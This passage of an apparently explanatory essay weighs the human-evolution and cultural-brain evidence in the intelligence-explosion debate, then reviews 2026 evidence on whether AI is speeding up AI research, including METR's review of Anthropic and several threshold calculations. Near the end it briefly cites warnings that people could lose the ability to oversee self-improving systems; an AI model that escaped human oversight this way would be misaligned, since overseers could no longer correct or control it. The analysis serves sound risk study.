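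### The argument from human ancestors

Yudkowsky infers from human evolution that modest improvements to a mind can bring enormous gains in power. Only humans have landed on the Moon, yet a human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. He thinks most of the difference in ability comes from how the brain works rather than its size. Natural selection produced the change by trial and error in roughly five million years, and he infers that minds able to improve themselves deliberately should progress much faster.

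He argues against Hanson that evolution did not need more and more time for each step, and he compares two intervals to support this. By his dates, 3.2 million years separate *Australopithecus*, an early upright relative of ours, from *Homo erectus*, and another 1.8 million separate *Homo erectus* from modern humans. If each improvement had taken ten times as much evolution as the one before, the second interval should be much longer than the first, but it is shorter. He concedes that these species are arbitrary markers and that nobody can measure the mental progress between them. Still, he thinks skulls, tools and campfires suggest steady or slightly accelerating progress.

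A further argument starts from the brain's energy use, which is about 20 per cent of the body's supply. If a mutation let the brain do the same work on 19 per cent, and extra thinking were worth little, natural selection would favour a smaller brain, with the saved energy going to other uses. Our ancestors' brains grew instead, so extra thinking must have continued to bring enough benefit to justify the energy it used. Yudkowsky compares this to cheaper lighting, which can lead people to spend more on light in total.

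However, natural selection favors traits that lead to more surviving children. A brain that helped its owner find more food or outwit a rival could be a net advantage without adding much to anyone's ability to do research. Yudkowsky acknowledges this gap, noting that the mathematician John von Neumann had only one child. He also allows that selection for better brains probably grew stronger as our ancestors began competing through cleverness. In that case, brains could have improved steadily even if each improvement was harder than the last, because the selection behind it was also stronger.

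### The collective brain

In *What Makes Us Smart?*, Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023) draw the opposite conclusion from the same past. They note that human skulls probably stopped getting larger at least 200,000 years ago. Farming began only about 10,000 years ago, so people had modern-sized brains but no farming for some 95 per cent of that time, and industry is a few centuries old. Something other than bigger brains must explain most of the later growth in human power.

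Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016), like Levy, credit cumulative culture for human power. In *Innovation in the collective brain*, they attribute this culture to a collective brain, a population whose members learn from one another. They compare the members to neurons, because no single person has to produce an invention, just as no single neuron has a thought. Different people independently arrived at calculus, the telephone and natural selection, which suggests that the necessary ideas were already circulating.

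This theory can also explain why brains grew. Larger brains could store more of what other people knew, and that knowledge helped people get the food that larger brains required. On this account, natural selection favored larger brains mostly because they helped people learn from others. The growth in brain size therefore fits both theories.

Another of Yudkowsky's arguments seems harder to answer. If each gain in intelligence were more difficult than the last, other species should have nearly caught up with the leader, as they have with other traits. Millions of species are poisonous, and none is so far ahead that it has taken over. But a threshold could also produce a single leader. Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, simulated populations whose members could learn alone or from each other. Culture built up over generations only when copying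 was very accurate. If the simulation began with animals that mostly learned alone, copying had to be almost perfect. One species might cross such a threshold while relatives with only slightly worse brains did not.

Genetic changes to the brain's wiring could have continued long after skulls stopped growing, and fossils would not show them, so a defender of Yudkowsky can object that skull size is a poor measure of a brain. But such changes probably don't explain farming or industry. People began spreading from Africa around 60,000 years ago, and the descendants of populations that separated soon afterwards all learn to read, write programs and do science when they have the chance. Their common ancestors probably already had the necessary brains, tens of thousands of years before anyone farmed.

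Yudkowsky takes the cultural explanation seriously. Speech and writing let thinking accumulate across people and centuries, and a species may be able to gain this advantage only once. If so, a machine as far above people as people are above chimpanzees would get no comparable benefit. He replies that people may have barely crossed the threshold for accumulating thought, since they can't copy a skill directly from one brain to another, as machines might be able to.

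But the first step across could be worth more than all the later ones, as a version of his own example shows. Suppose a society's achievements depend on the most thinking its members can combine. A thousand people who pool 1 per cent of their thinking combine ten people's worth, which is more than a hundred million people achieve if they pool nothing. But a hundred million people who pool 1 per cent combine a million people's worth, which is far more than a thousand people achieve by pooling everything. Yudkowsky counters with the printing press, which seems to have brought larger gains than speech or writing had. If so, better ways of sharing knowledge may keep bringing gains.

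### Children, apes and monkeys

If humans differed from apes only in having more general intelligence, young children should do better than apes at every kind of problem. *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (Herrmann, Call and colleagues, 2007) tested this with 105 German children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. All did the same 16 tasks, which took three to five hours over several days. The physical tasks involved finding hidden rewards, comparing quantities and understanding causes. The social tasks involved learning from a demonstration, communicating, and working out what someone was looking at or trying to do.

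On the physical tasks, children and chimpanzees both responded correctly about 68 per cent of the time, and orangutans about 59 per cent. On the social tasks, children scored about 74 per cent and both kinds of ape between 33 and 36 per cent. Among the physical tasks, chimpanzees were better than children at combining quantities and at using a stick to reach a reward, while children were better at three tasks that required judging a cause before acting.

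Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have special early skills for learning from others, which help them develop all their other abilities. The result is strong evidence against toddlers having a uniform advantage over apes. It is weaker evidence about adults, because the chimpanzees were ten years old on average, and a toddler who matches a ten-year-old chimpanzee may later surpass it. The social comparison also favoured the children somewhat because the experimenter was always human, although the apes had grown up in close contact with people.

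Lewis Dean and colleagues (2012), in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture*, tested whether groups could build on earlier solutions. They gave children aged three and four, chimpanzees and capuchin monkeys a puzzle box with three stages, which became harder and offered better rewards. Only one of 33 chimpanzees had solved the third stage after 30 hours, and no capuchin had solved it after 53. The children had two and a half hours, and in five of their eight groups at least two children solved it.

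The children taught one another, copied one another's actions and gave away some of the stickers they won. Those who received more of this help tended to get further. The chimpanzees and capuchins mostly treated the box as a way to get food for themselves. The link between help and success is a correlation, and the children could already talk, so the experiment doesn't show which of these habits mattered most. Chimpanzees don't entirely lack these habits, either. *Collective knowledge and the dynamics of culture in chimpanzees* describes a group in which several animals' separate explorations combined into a new technique, which others then learned by watching.

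Both experiments suggest that a major difference between human and ape brains is that human brains make it much easier to learn from other people. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that a modest change in brains had enormous effects, but also the claim that most of those effects came through culture.

### Larger groups in the laboratory

Experiments can vary how connected people are while keeping their brains roughly the same. Henrich and Muthukrishna describe one in which participants learned to tie climbing knots or to reproduce a picture with photo-editing software, then passed their skills to the next "generation" of participants. Some learners had access to more teachers than others. By the tenth and last generation, the worst performer in the group with more teachers did better than the best performer in the group with fewer.

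Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental evidence for the influence of group size on cultural complexity*, had men play a computer game in groups of two, four, eight or sixteen. Players could make a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net. They first saw a demonstration of both, and between rounds they could study how other members of their group had done. Larger groups lost less of what the demonstrations had taught them, improved on it more often, and were more likely to keep using both techniques.

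Chance explains part of this. If each player has a 20 per cent chance of making the net correctly, at least one will succeed in 36 per cent of pairs but in 97 per cent of groups of sixteen. The theory says larger populations keep their skills in the same way, provided the others recognise and copy whoever succeeded. A more serious limitation is that the tasks were short and mainly tested whether people could preserve or refine something they had seen, so they can't show how a large group of ordinary people would compare with a much more intelligent individual.

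More connection isn't always better, because if everyone quickly adopts the best current solution, nobody develops the alternatives that might eventually surpass it. Henrich and Muthukrishna give the example of electric cars, which made up over a third of the cars built in the United States in 1900. They largely vanished from American roads for a century after Henry Ford introduced the cheaper, longer-range Model T in 1908. In some experiments, groups whose subgroups had only partial contact did better than fully connected ones.

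Within the field, Singh and Derex argue in *Beyond social learning* that this emphasis on copying has distracted researchers from the other mechanisms that make culture evolve. Derex is also a main source of the evidence on group size.

### The dispute over Tasmania

Tasmania is the best-known case of a small population that seems to have lost technology. Rising seas cut it off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand Tasmanians used far fewer kinds of tool than mainland Aboriginal people. Earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish, but they stopped doing both thousands of years before Europeans arrived.

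Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, blamed the small population and assumed that Tasmanians were as intelligent as anyone else. In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most people do worse than that person, but a few happen to do better, and the next generation copies the best of them. In each generation, average skill changes by

−α + β(0.577 + ln N)

Here *N* is the number of learners, α is how much skill a typical copier loses, and β is how widely the copiers' results vary. A larger population is more likely to include someone who improves on the original. If α is eight times β, skill rises in populations larger than about 1,700 and falls in smaller ones. For a harder technique, with α nine times β, the threshold is about 4,600. A population of 4,000 would therefore keep the easier technique and gradually lose the harder one.

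This matches the Tasmanian pattern, but nobody has measured α or β for bone tools or fishing, so the model could match many other patterns just as well. The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that hunter-gatherers' tools depend more on their environment, including how risky their food supply is and how often they move. Tasmanians may also have had good reasons to give up fishing and bone tools if other foods yielded more for the same effort and they no longer needed the tools.

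Krist Vaesen and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, argued more broadly that models like Henrich's make unrealistic assumptions about how people learn and lack support from the archaeological and ethnographic evidence. But Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010), in *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, compared ten Pacific island societies and found more kinds of fishing tool in those with larger populations. Ten societies are a small sample, and Tasmania is a single uncertain case. Together, the Oceania comparison and the Tasmanian case make it plausible that a shrinking or isolated population can lose skills, but they don't establish that this happened in Tasmania.

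### More people, more ideas

Michael Kremer applied similar reasoning to the whole world in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993), the study that Ord cites on the long acceleration of population growth. Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of thinking of something useful and that everyone can use an idea once somebody has had it, so twice as many people improve technology twice as fast. He also assumes that, until recently, technology limited how many people the land could feed. Better technology therefore led to more people, who had more ideas, and each doubling of the population took about half as long as the one before.

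In this model, human intelligence does not increase. The early part of the record is poor evidence for that assumption, because brains were still growing a million years ago and population estimates for that time are very rough. The last 10,000 years are more useful, since growth sped up enormously while brain size stayed the same or fell slightly.

Kremer also compared regions that rising seas had separated at the end of the last ice age. By about 1500, Europe, Asia and Africa, which together formed the most populous region, had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. The comparison fits his model, but it includes only a handful of regions, which also differed in their crops, animals and climate. Kremer's evidence also overlaps with Henrich's, since both include Tasmania.

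American patents provide more recent evidence. Henrich and Muthukrishna report that patents per person in a county doubled in the two decades after a railway arrived. Railways also brought customers and investment, so new connections between people may not explain the whole increase. A change in immigration law is more informative. After the United States restricted immigration from eastern and southern Europe in 1924, patenting by native-born Americans fell by 62 per cent in the fields where eastern Europeans had been active. The native-born inventors had lost colleagues but were presumably as intelligent as before.

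### Why the population loop broke

The same acceleration lay behind the failed forecast that Thorstad uses as a warning. Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, in *Doomsday* (1960), gave the date on which the world's population would become infinite as Friday, 13 November 2026. Their formula was

population = 179 billion ÷ (2026.87 − year)^0.99

The table compares it with later estimates of world population, in billions.

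| Year | Formula | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |

In early October 2026, five weeks before the date, the formula gives more than a trillion people. The actual figure is about 8.3 billion.

The loop broke because people chose to have smaller families as they became richer and better educated and fewer of their children died, not because they ran out of ideas or food. Technology kept improving, but it no longer produced a proportionate increase in the number of people who could have ideas. Population growth peaked at about 2 per cent a year in the late 1960s and has since fallen below 1 per cent.

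The population was still ahead of the formula in 1990, more than twenty years after that peak, so anyone who looked only at the total could have missed that the process behind the forecast had stopped. For a similar loop in AI, the most useful early warning of a slowdown would be a weakening link between better machines and further improvement, which could appear well before capability fell behind the trend.

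### What carries over to machines

Better individual minds and more connected minds are distinct causes of human power, but each seems to need the other. Franklin's crew died without local knowledge, despite having human brains. In the late 1940s and early 1950s, the psychologists Keith and Catherine Hayes raised a chimpanzee called Viki in their home like a child, but after years of training she could say only about four words. Muthukrishna and Henrich also accept that culture depends on individual ability, since in their model cumulative culture is more likely to begin among animals that are already good at learning alone.

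This dependence makes it hard to say how much of humans' power came from brains and how much from culture. If the two multiply each other's effects, a species with both has an enormous advantage over one with neither, but no particular share of that advantage can be assigned to brains. For AI, it is more useful to ask how much a further improvement in either would add.

AI could supply both more capable individual minds and large numbers of connected ones, but it can supply the large numbers more easily. *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* lists three influences on innovation: how many people are in contact, how accurately they pass on what they know, and how much they differ. Copying gives machines an advantage in the first two but makes them less varied. Connecting the copies closely could reduce that variety further if they all quickly settled on one approach.

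Machines could also restore the link that broke in Kremer's loop, because revenue from useful discoveries could pay for computers to run more machine researchers. The number of machine researchers would not depend on how many children people want, and copying a trained model takes far less time than raising a child. AI progress might therefore accelerate even if the cultural theory is right, though the loop would weaken if companies stopped spending their gains on computers or governments limited how many they could run.

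The benefit of the extra minds is uncertain because theories of human progress make different predictions. In Kremer's basic model, a million times as many minds improve technology a million times as fast. In Henrich's, if α is eight times β, a millionfold increase in population from 10,000 to 10 billion makes skill grow only about nine times as fast. The two results aren't strictly comparable, since Henrich models a single skill and Kremer all of technology. Yudkowsky also expects little from adding more human researchers, but he mainly blames the way people organise research, a problem that machines might not share. He cites Kasparov's chess win over thousands of online opponents, but acknowledges that Kasparov was reading their discussions during the game, which weakens the evidence.

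Human history provides much less evidence about the effect of better individual minds. According to LSE's *Our collective genius and why we are all getting smarter* (2016), Muthukrishna advises would-be innovators that it is "better to be social rather than smart". That may well be good advice for people, whose brains are all fairly similar, but it wouldn't necessarily apply to a machine that differed from us as much as we differ from chimpanzees. Yudkowsky's comparison covers a difference that large, but it can't separate the effect of better brains from the effect of the culture they made possible.

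Ancient DNA might help test these accounts of human success. If gene variants that improve learning spread shortly before bursts of new technology, that would support Yudkowsky's account. If the bursts instead followed growth in population or trade, with no such genetic change, that would support Henrich and Muthukrishna's. But scientists know too little about how particular variants affect thinking for this test to be decisive yet.

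Researchers can vary individual ability and shared knowledge separately in machines. They could give the same total computing power to one strong model or to many copies of a weaker one, and test each setup with and without a shared record of what earlier attempts had found. Each setup would work for many rounds on problems with no published answers. If the weaker models with a record eventually overtook the strong model without one, numbers and accumulated knowledge would matter more than individual ability. If no number of weaker models could solve what the strong model solved alone, individual ability would matter more. The strong model might also gain far more from the record than the weaker ones, in which case better minds would make shared knowledge more valuable, as they probably did for our ancestors.

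## Whether AI research is already accelerating itself

Human evolution provides no example of a mind redesigning itself, but AI companies now use their own systems to help build the next ones. Their records could show directly whether the feedback loop Good described is running. Discussions of these records often mix up four claims:

1. AI helps with AI research.
2. AI does most of the work.
3. AI progress has become faster because of it.
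4. The acceleration would continue even if the number of researchers and the amount of computing power stopped growing.

Each claim in the list is stronger than the one before it, and accepting one doesn't require accepting the next. A company could let machines write all its code and progress no faster, if writing code had never limited its progress. It could also progress twice as fast as before for years without speeding up any further.

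The term "recursive self-improvement" adds to the confusion. In the *Technical primer* that the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published in November 2026, it usually means research that machines carry out with no human intervention. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, uses it for any runaway acceleration in which current AI helps to improve future AI, and thinks the world is already in the "early-to-middle stages". People using these different definitions could agree on every fact and still disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun.

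### How much of the work machines do

Nobody seriously disputes that AI helps with AI research, but most of the evidence for how much it helps comes from the AI companies themselves. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, a September 2026 paper by Alan Chan and 21 others, collects several of their figures. Anthropic says AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code it approved in May 2026, up from low single digits in January 2025. Google says it uses AI in almost all coding work. Anthropic also reports that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But extra lines don't necessarily make a program better, and engineers may still decide what the code should do.

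Anthropic's figures on research tasks are more informative. According to Tadepalli, Anthropic divided its work on developing models into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time spent on it, and rated how far AI had automated each one. The share of this work that its model Claude "leads", with people supervising only at a high level, rose from about 1 per cent early in 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Claude led or collaborated on more than 90 per cent of the tasks but completed none entirely by itself. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

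On these figures, AI does most of the coding at Anthropic but leads only about a quarter of the research. OpenAI made a similar claim in September 2026, saying it had built an "automated research intern", which it defined as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. People still choose what to study. OpenAI based the claim on its own measurements.

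The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks OpenAI's data show how much help such a system still needs. On research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human intervention 86 per cent of the time. He estimates that over the first seven months of 2026 they succeeded 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes, and the July results were close to the average for the period. METR estimated from its tests that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could complete three-hour coding tasks 80 per cent of the time. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, Naam would have expected about four hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is 16 times as long as the figure for OpenAI's real research.

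The comparison isn't exact, as Naam says, because the tasks differ. METR's tasks are self-contained, while a real research task may depend on knowledge that only the team has. Researchers may also give better models harder tasks, so models could improve somewhat while the success rate stays flat. Even so, the figure fits with OpenAI's claim about the intern, because a system that often fails when left alone for an hour may still be useful on a project lasting several days if somebody corrects it along the way.

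Tests of specific skills suggest where people are still needed. According to Cunningham and colleagues, recent models generally beat human experts at optimisation problems, such as making a program run faster, even when the experts have 8 to 40 hours. The same models often fail at complicated debugging. Anthropic also compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. Its 2025 models beat the researchers half the time, and Mythos Preview did so 64 per cent of the time in April 2026. This is also a company's own test, but if the result holds, AI is improving at some of the judgement that people usually consider hardest to automate.

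Attempts to automate whole research projects have had mixed results. Chan and colleagues describe an early proof of concept in which a single system came up with ideas, tested them and wrote up the results. Reviewers accepted its paper for a workshop at a leading machine-learning conference. But *Why LLMs aren't scientists yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) examined four attempts at autonomous research and, according to Cunningham and colleagues, found weaknesses both in judging which ideas were worth pursuing and in carrying out the work. A handful of projects can't establish a failure rate, but they test whether AI can take a research question all the way to a sound result, which the share of machine-written code doesn't measure.

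### Whether progress has become faster

Most people who use AI at work say it makes them more productive, but they disagree about how much. Technical workers in a METR survey published in May 2026 reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, while Anthropic staff reported about 4 times. Such reports are unreliable. An influential METR study from 2025 found that AI made experienced software developers less productive. Models have improved a great deal since then, but people still struggle to judge how long their work would have taken without AI.

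Measuring the models' progress avoids this problem. Anthropic plans to have stronger security and monitoring in place by the time AI speeds up its research enough to produce two years of progress in one. In its August 2026 risk report, it said it did not believe its models had reached this threshold. It then gave METR 11 weeks to examine the claim, with access to internal test scores, data on how it trains models, and interviews with staff.

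According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR estimated in a November publication that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The main evidence was a graph of test scores, which began rising about twice as fast around October 2025. The graph included three internal models that were better than any Anthropic had released. TRT Haber's *Yapay zeka modelleri kendi kendini daha hızlı eğitmeye başladı*, a Turkish news report, puts the estimate at 1.9 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. The result covers only tasks that are easy to measure.

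METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to AI. It ruled out faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models. It also argued that new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it lasted so long. But Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind the 80 per cent figure from the public report, including most of the evidence METR found most convincing. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on AI's share of the speed-up, which is the part of the finding that matters most here.

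METR's central estimate is consistent with what Anthropic said in August. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase, AI alone makes it roughly 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast, which is less than double. At the top of METR's range, AI would have more than doubled the pace. Even so, Anthropic could have been right in August and passed the doubling threshold later, because its report came out before METR's review ended.

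Linch points out that doubling the rate of progress requires more than doubling the rate of research, because AI assistance doesn't directly increase the supply of chips. Suppose that each year training compute grows 4.5-fold and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together improve models as much as a 13.5-fold increase in compute would. If progress were 1.9 times as fast on a logarithmic scale, the equivalent increase would be about 140-fold. To achieve this with compute still growing 4.5-fold, algorithms would have to become about 31 times as efficient each year, slightly more than three times their earlier pace on the same scale.

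Other companies have made less specific claims. According to therandomarchivist's personal blog, *2027*, Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, told investors in October that AI was already speeding up how Google trains and releases models. An executive's remark to investors is much weaker evidence than an outside review.

The METR finding is the best public evidence that AI has already made AI progress faster, but it doesn't show that the acceleration would sustain itself. A single speedup would make the trend line steeper once, while a self-sustaining loop would keep making it steeper, even with fixed staff and computing power. Anthropic's inputs were growing throughout, and one year is too short to tell which occurred. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare*, a Romanian news report, says METR found no conclusive evidence of major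 obstacles that would slow progress in the coming year, but warned that AI could not yet make very large, fully autonomous contributions to the essential stages of training.

### The 15 per cent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the present loop is strong enough to sustain itself. Their test multiplies three elasticities, and the acceleration sustains itself if the product is greater than 1:

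1. **The return to research.** If algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple each year, as they assume, 1 per cent more effort brings about 1 per cent more efficiency, so this number is 1.
2. **The effect of efficiency on capability.** In past models, each doubling of training compute added about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds the same.
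3. **The effect of capability on research.** This is how much one more point on the index raises research productivity. There is almost no direct evidence for this number, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

For algorithmic progress to keep its pace, each added point of capability must make research about 15 per cent more productive. Suppose algorithms become twice as efficient, which raises capability by 4.5 points. At 15 per cent per point, total research effort roughly doubles. This is just enough to double efficiency again in the same time, even though the next improvements are harder to find. At 9 per cent per point, research effort rises by only about half, and the next doubling takes longer.

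The 9 per cent figure comes from comparing two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain, which Cunningham and colleagues spread over the 16 points to get about 9 per cent per point. The table shows how much the result depends on that fourfold figure, which is probably too high. The last column is the product of the three numbers, which must exceed 1.

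| Productivity gain over 16 points | Gain per point | Strength of the loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times (low end of METR's survey) | 2% | 0.14 |
| 2 times (high end of METR's survey) | 4% | 0.28 |
| 4 times (Anthropic's engineers) | 9% | 0.56 |
| 12 times | 17% | 1.01 |

TRT Haber reports that Anthropic staff claimed gains of up to 12 times, the figure in the last row, in informal surveys, though METR warned that these claims were not firm evidence. Anthropic's internal models had also improved by the time of METR's review, so the gain would have to be spread over more than 16 points and would be smaller per point.

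The average return per point can also understate the current return. If productivity rose fourfold over the 16 points but the first 8 contributed nothing, each of the last 8 would have raised it by about 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, since moving from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than moving from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, so they don't rule out self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

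The present loop looks weaker for two other reasons. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to its own coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing tenfold a year while efficiency still triples, the return to research is about 0.5 rather than 1, and the threshold rises to more than 30 per cent per point. Making engineers more productive also doesn't speed up research by the same amount, because experiments need computing power as well as people.

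### A loop five to ten times too weak

Naam thinks today's loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, which corresponds to a loop strength of 0.1 to 0.2 in the table. The calibration by Cunningham and colleagues implies that it would have to be a little less than twice as strong. The gap Naam estimates would take much longer to close.

Most of the difference between the calibration's result and Naam's could come from how one counts the engineers' gains. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a leading model. If labour is a third of the research input, making workers four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold. The strength of the loop then falls from 0.56 to 0.19, and it would have to be about five times stronger to reach 1. If workers become only twice as productive,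 it would have to be about 11 times stronger.

Naam expects AI to reach superhuman ability in fields where computers can check answers easily, such as formal mathematics and parts of programming. He doubts that this ability will carry over to everything else without a major conceptual breakthrough. Cunningham and colleagues also think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. But they point out that a narrow system optimizing only its benchmark scores might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help in almost every field.

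### Efficiency and capability

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) reaches a result more favourable to an explosion. Tadepalli scores his two conditions, efficiency gains and the automation of the remaining human tasks (capability), on a scale where a value above 1 is sufficient. Efficiency scores 1.07 and capability scores 3.45.

The capability score starts from METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. These have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He then uses the lengths of METR's tasks to estimate how research is divided between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon would automate about 60 per cent of the work that only people can still do. At that rate, better software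 alone would cut the human share of research by about two-thirds a year.

This calculation depends on how fast the horizon grows, not on how long it is. If real research tasks were always 16 times harder than METR's, the score would be the same. But Naam reads the OpenAI data as showing that the horizon on real tasks hardly grew for seven months. With the other inputs unchanged, Tadepalli's capability condition fails if the horizon takes more than about 15 months to double. If OpenAI's figures for real work stay flat for another year, and researchers aren't giving the models harder tasks, the figures will be a serious problem for his result.

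The ranges around both scores are wide. In his simulations, capability improved fast enough 85 per cent of the time and efficiency 56 per cent of the time, but both did so in only 49 per cent. Efficiency was the lower of the two scores in 80 per cent of the simulations, so it is the more likely obstacle. If an AI became better than the best people at choosing research directions, the model would count it only as a more efficient worker, which might understate how much it would speed up research.

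The estimates seem to conflict partly because they measure different things. The table puts them on a common scale, where a self-improvement loop needs a value above 1 to sustain itself.

| Estimate | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Naam | 0.1–0.2 | How strong is the loop now? |
| Cunningham and colleagues | 0.56 | How strong is the loop now? |
| Tadepalli, efficiency | 1.07 | Would efficiency rise fast enough once AI does nearly all the research? |
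| Tadepalli, capability | 3.45 | Is AI taking over human tasks fast enough? |

Cunningham and colleagues estimate the return to research at 1, very close to Tadepalli's 1.07 for efficiency. Both divide the growth of efficiency by the growth of research inputs. Their final results differ because Cunningham and colleagues then reduce the return to reflect how little today's models add to research, while Tadepalli's condition describes the long run, when AI does nearly all of it. The two results are compatible, since the loop may be too weak now and approach the threshold as automation spreads. Even then, the estimated return would be so close to the threshold of 1 that a modest error in the data could put it on the wrong side.

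### The warning of September 2026

Chan and colleagues argue that governments should prepare before the evidence is conclusive. Chan's co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and Jakub Pachocki and Jack Clark, who hold senior positions at OpenAI and Anthropic. Their involvement makes the paper harder to dismiss as outsiders' speculation, though people at AI companies also have an interest in making their technology seem powerful. Chan and colleagues accept that productivity gains have not yet reached the level an intelligence explosion would require, but say newer systems are probably approaching it.

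Its main argument concerns the size of the workforce that automation would create. Once AI can do expert-level research at today's running costs, a single leading company could use its computing power to run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands of people such companies employ now. According to the paper, with full automation, even the present rate of efficiency gains would multiply this workforce 100-fold over months or years, while the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. A 100-fold increase takes a little over four years if efficiency triples each year, and two years if efficiency rises tenfold each year.

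Chan and colleagues name four obstacles: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that are hard to automate, and steps that take a fixed amount of time. Training a leading model can take three months or more, and after 2028 the supply of text on the internet will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. Companies might avoid some of the training delay by repeatedly improving one model after its initial training. In programming and mathematics, they can replace some of the missing data by having models attempt problems and learn from the results, but in biology, feedback often has to come from slow experiments.

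For diminishing returns, the paper uses Ho and Whitfill's estimates that returns to research would be between 1.2 and 1.9 after full automation. If returns stayed at those levels and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times as fast within about 18 months. In Tadepalli's version of the model, a tenfold acceleration requires cumulative research, adjusted for duplicated effort, to grow about 13-fold if returns are 1.9, but 100,000-fold if they are 1.2. Returns would probably change long before research had grown that much.

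The paper warns that fast progress could leave governments too little time to respond, that people could lose the ability to oversee systems they no longer build themselves, and that one company or country could gain far more power than any rival. These risks don't require infinite growth, since even a temporary acceleration could bring dangerous abilities several years earlier than expected, before anyone had prepared for them.

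Political opposition might prevent this. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Fewer data centres would slow any loop that depends on more computing power, but would have less effect on one that relies on software improvements alone.

### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Twenty considered automating AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first becomes very good at coding and then gradually takes on whole research projects. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, although doubts about explosive growth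 came up in 16 interviews.

Eleven researchers mentioned computing power as a possible limit, and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between having good research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected the ideas to be harder to automate. Two of them thought the real difficulty was recognising good ideas, since machines can easily produce many. Trehan and Chopra found weaknesses in both ideas and execution, so execution may not be a solved problem either.

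Researchers interviewed at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, and said they had watched earlier objections fail. Academics more often expected major obstacles. Both groups have reasons to be biased. People who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join these companies, which have to impress investors. Academics said that their profession rewards scepticism and that raising the subject could make a researcher look like a crackpot.

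The interviews are better evidence about the reasons researchers give than about how common each view is, because Field and colleagues did not randomly select the 182 people they invited. They also used Claude to classify some of the answers. The interviews took place just before METR's estimated change of pace in October 2025, so some participants may have changed their minds since.

In August 2025, the median expert in a METR study gave a 20 per cent chance that growth in effective compute, which combines computing power and algorithmic efficiency, would become three times as fast by 2029. The median superforecaster, someone with an exceptional record of predicting events, gave 8 per cent. METR's later estimate for Anthropic was 1.9 times, with 3 at the top of the range. The two measures are not identical, but the later estimate is a reason to think the forecasts were too low.

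### Measurements that would settle the matter

Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much companies spend running AI for research, or how that compares with what they spend on salaries and experiments. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to tell regulators and outside auditors how much they spend on each, how fast efficiency is improving, and what share of research contributions AI produces. With these figures, outsiders could replace several assumptions in the calibration with measurements, but they would still need to know how much research productivity rises when AI becomes more capable.

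A company could measure this by giving otherwise similar research teams models of different capability. Every team would have the same number of people, the same computing power for experiments and the same goal, such as reducing the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance. Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 differ by only one point on the index, so even a 15 per cent effect might be hard to distinguish from ordinary differences between teams. Models ten points apart would make a better comparison. At 15 per cent per point, teams with the better model would be about four times as productive, and at 9 per cent about 2.4 times.

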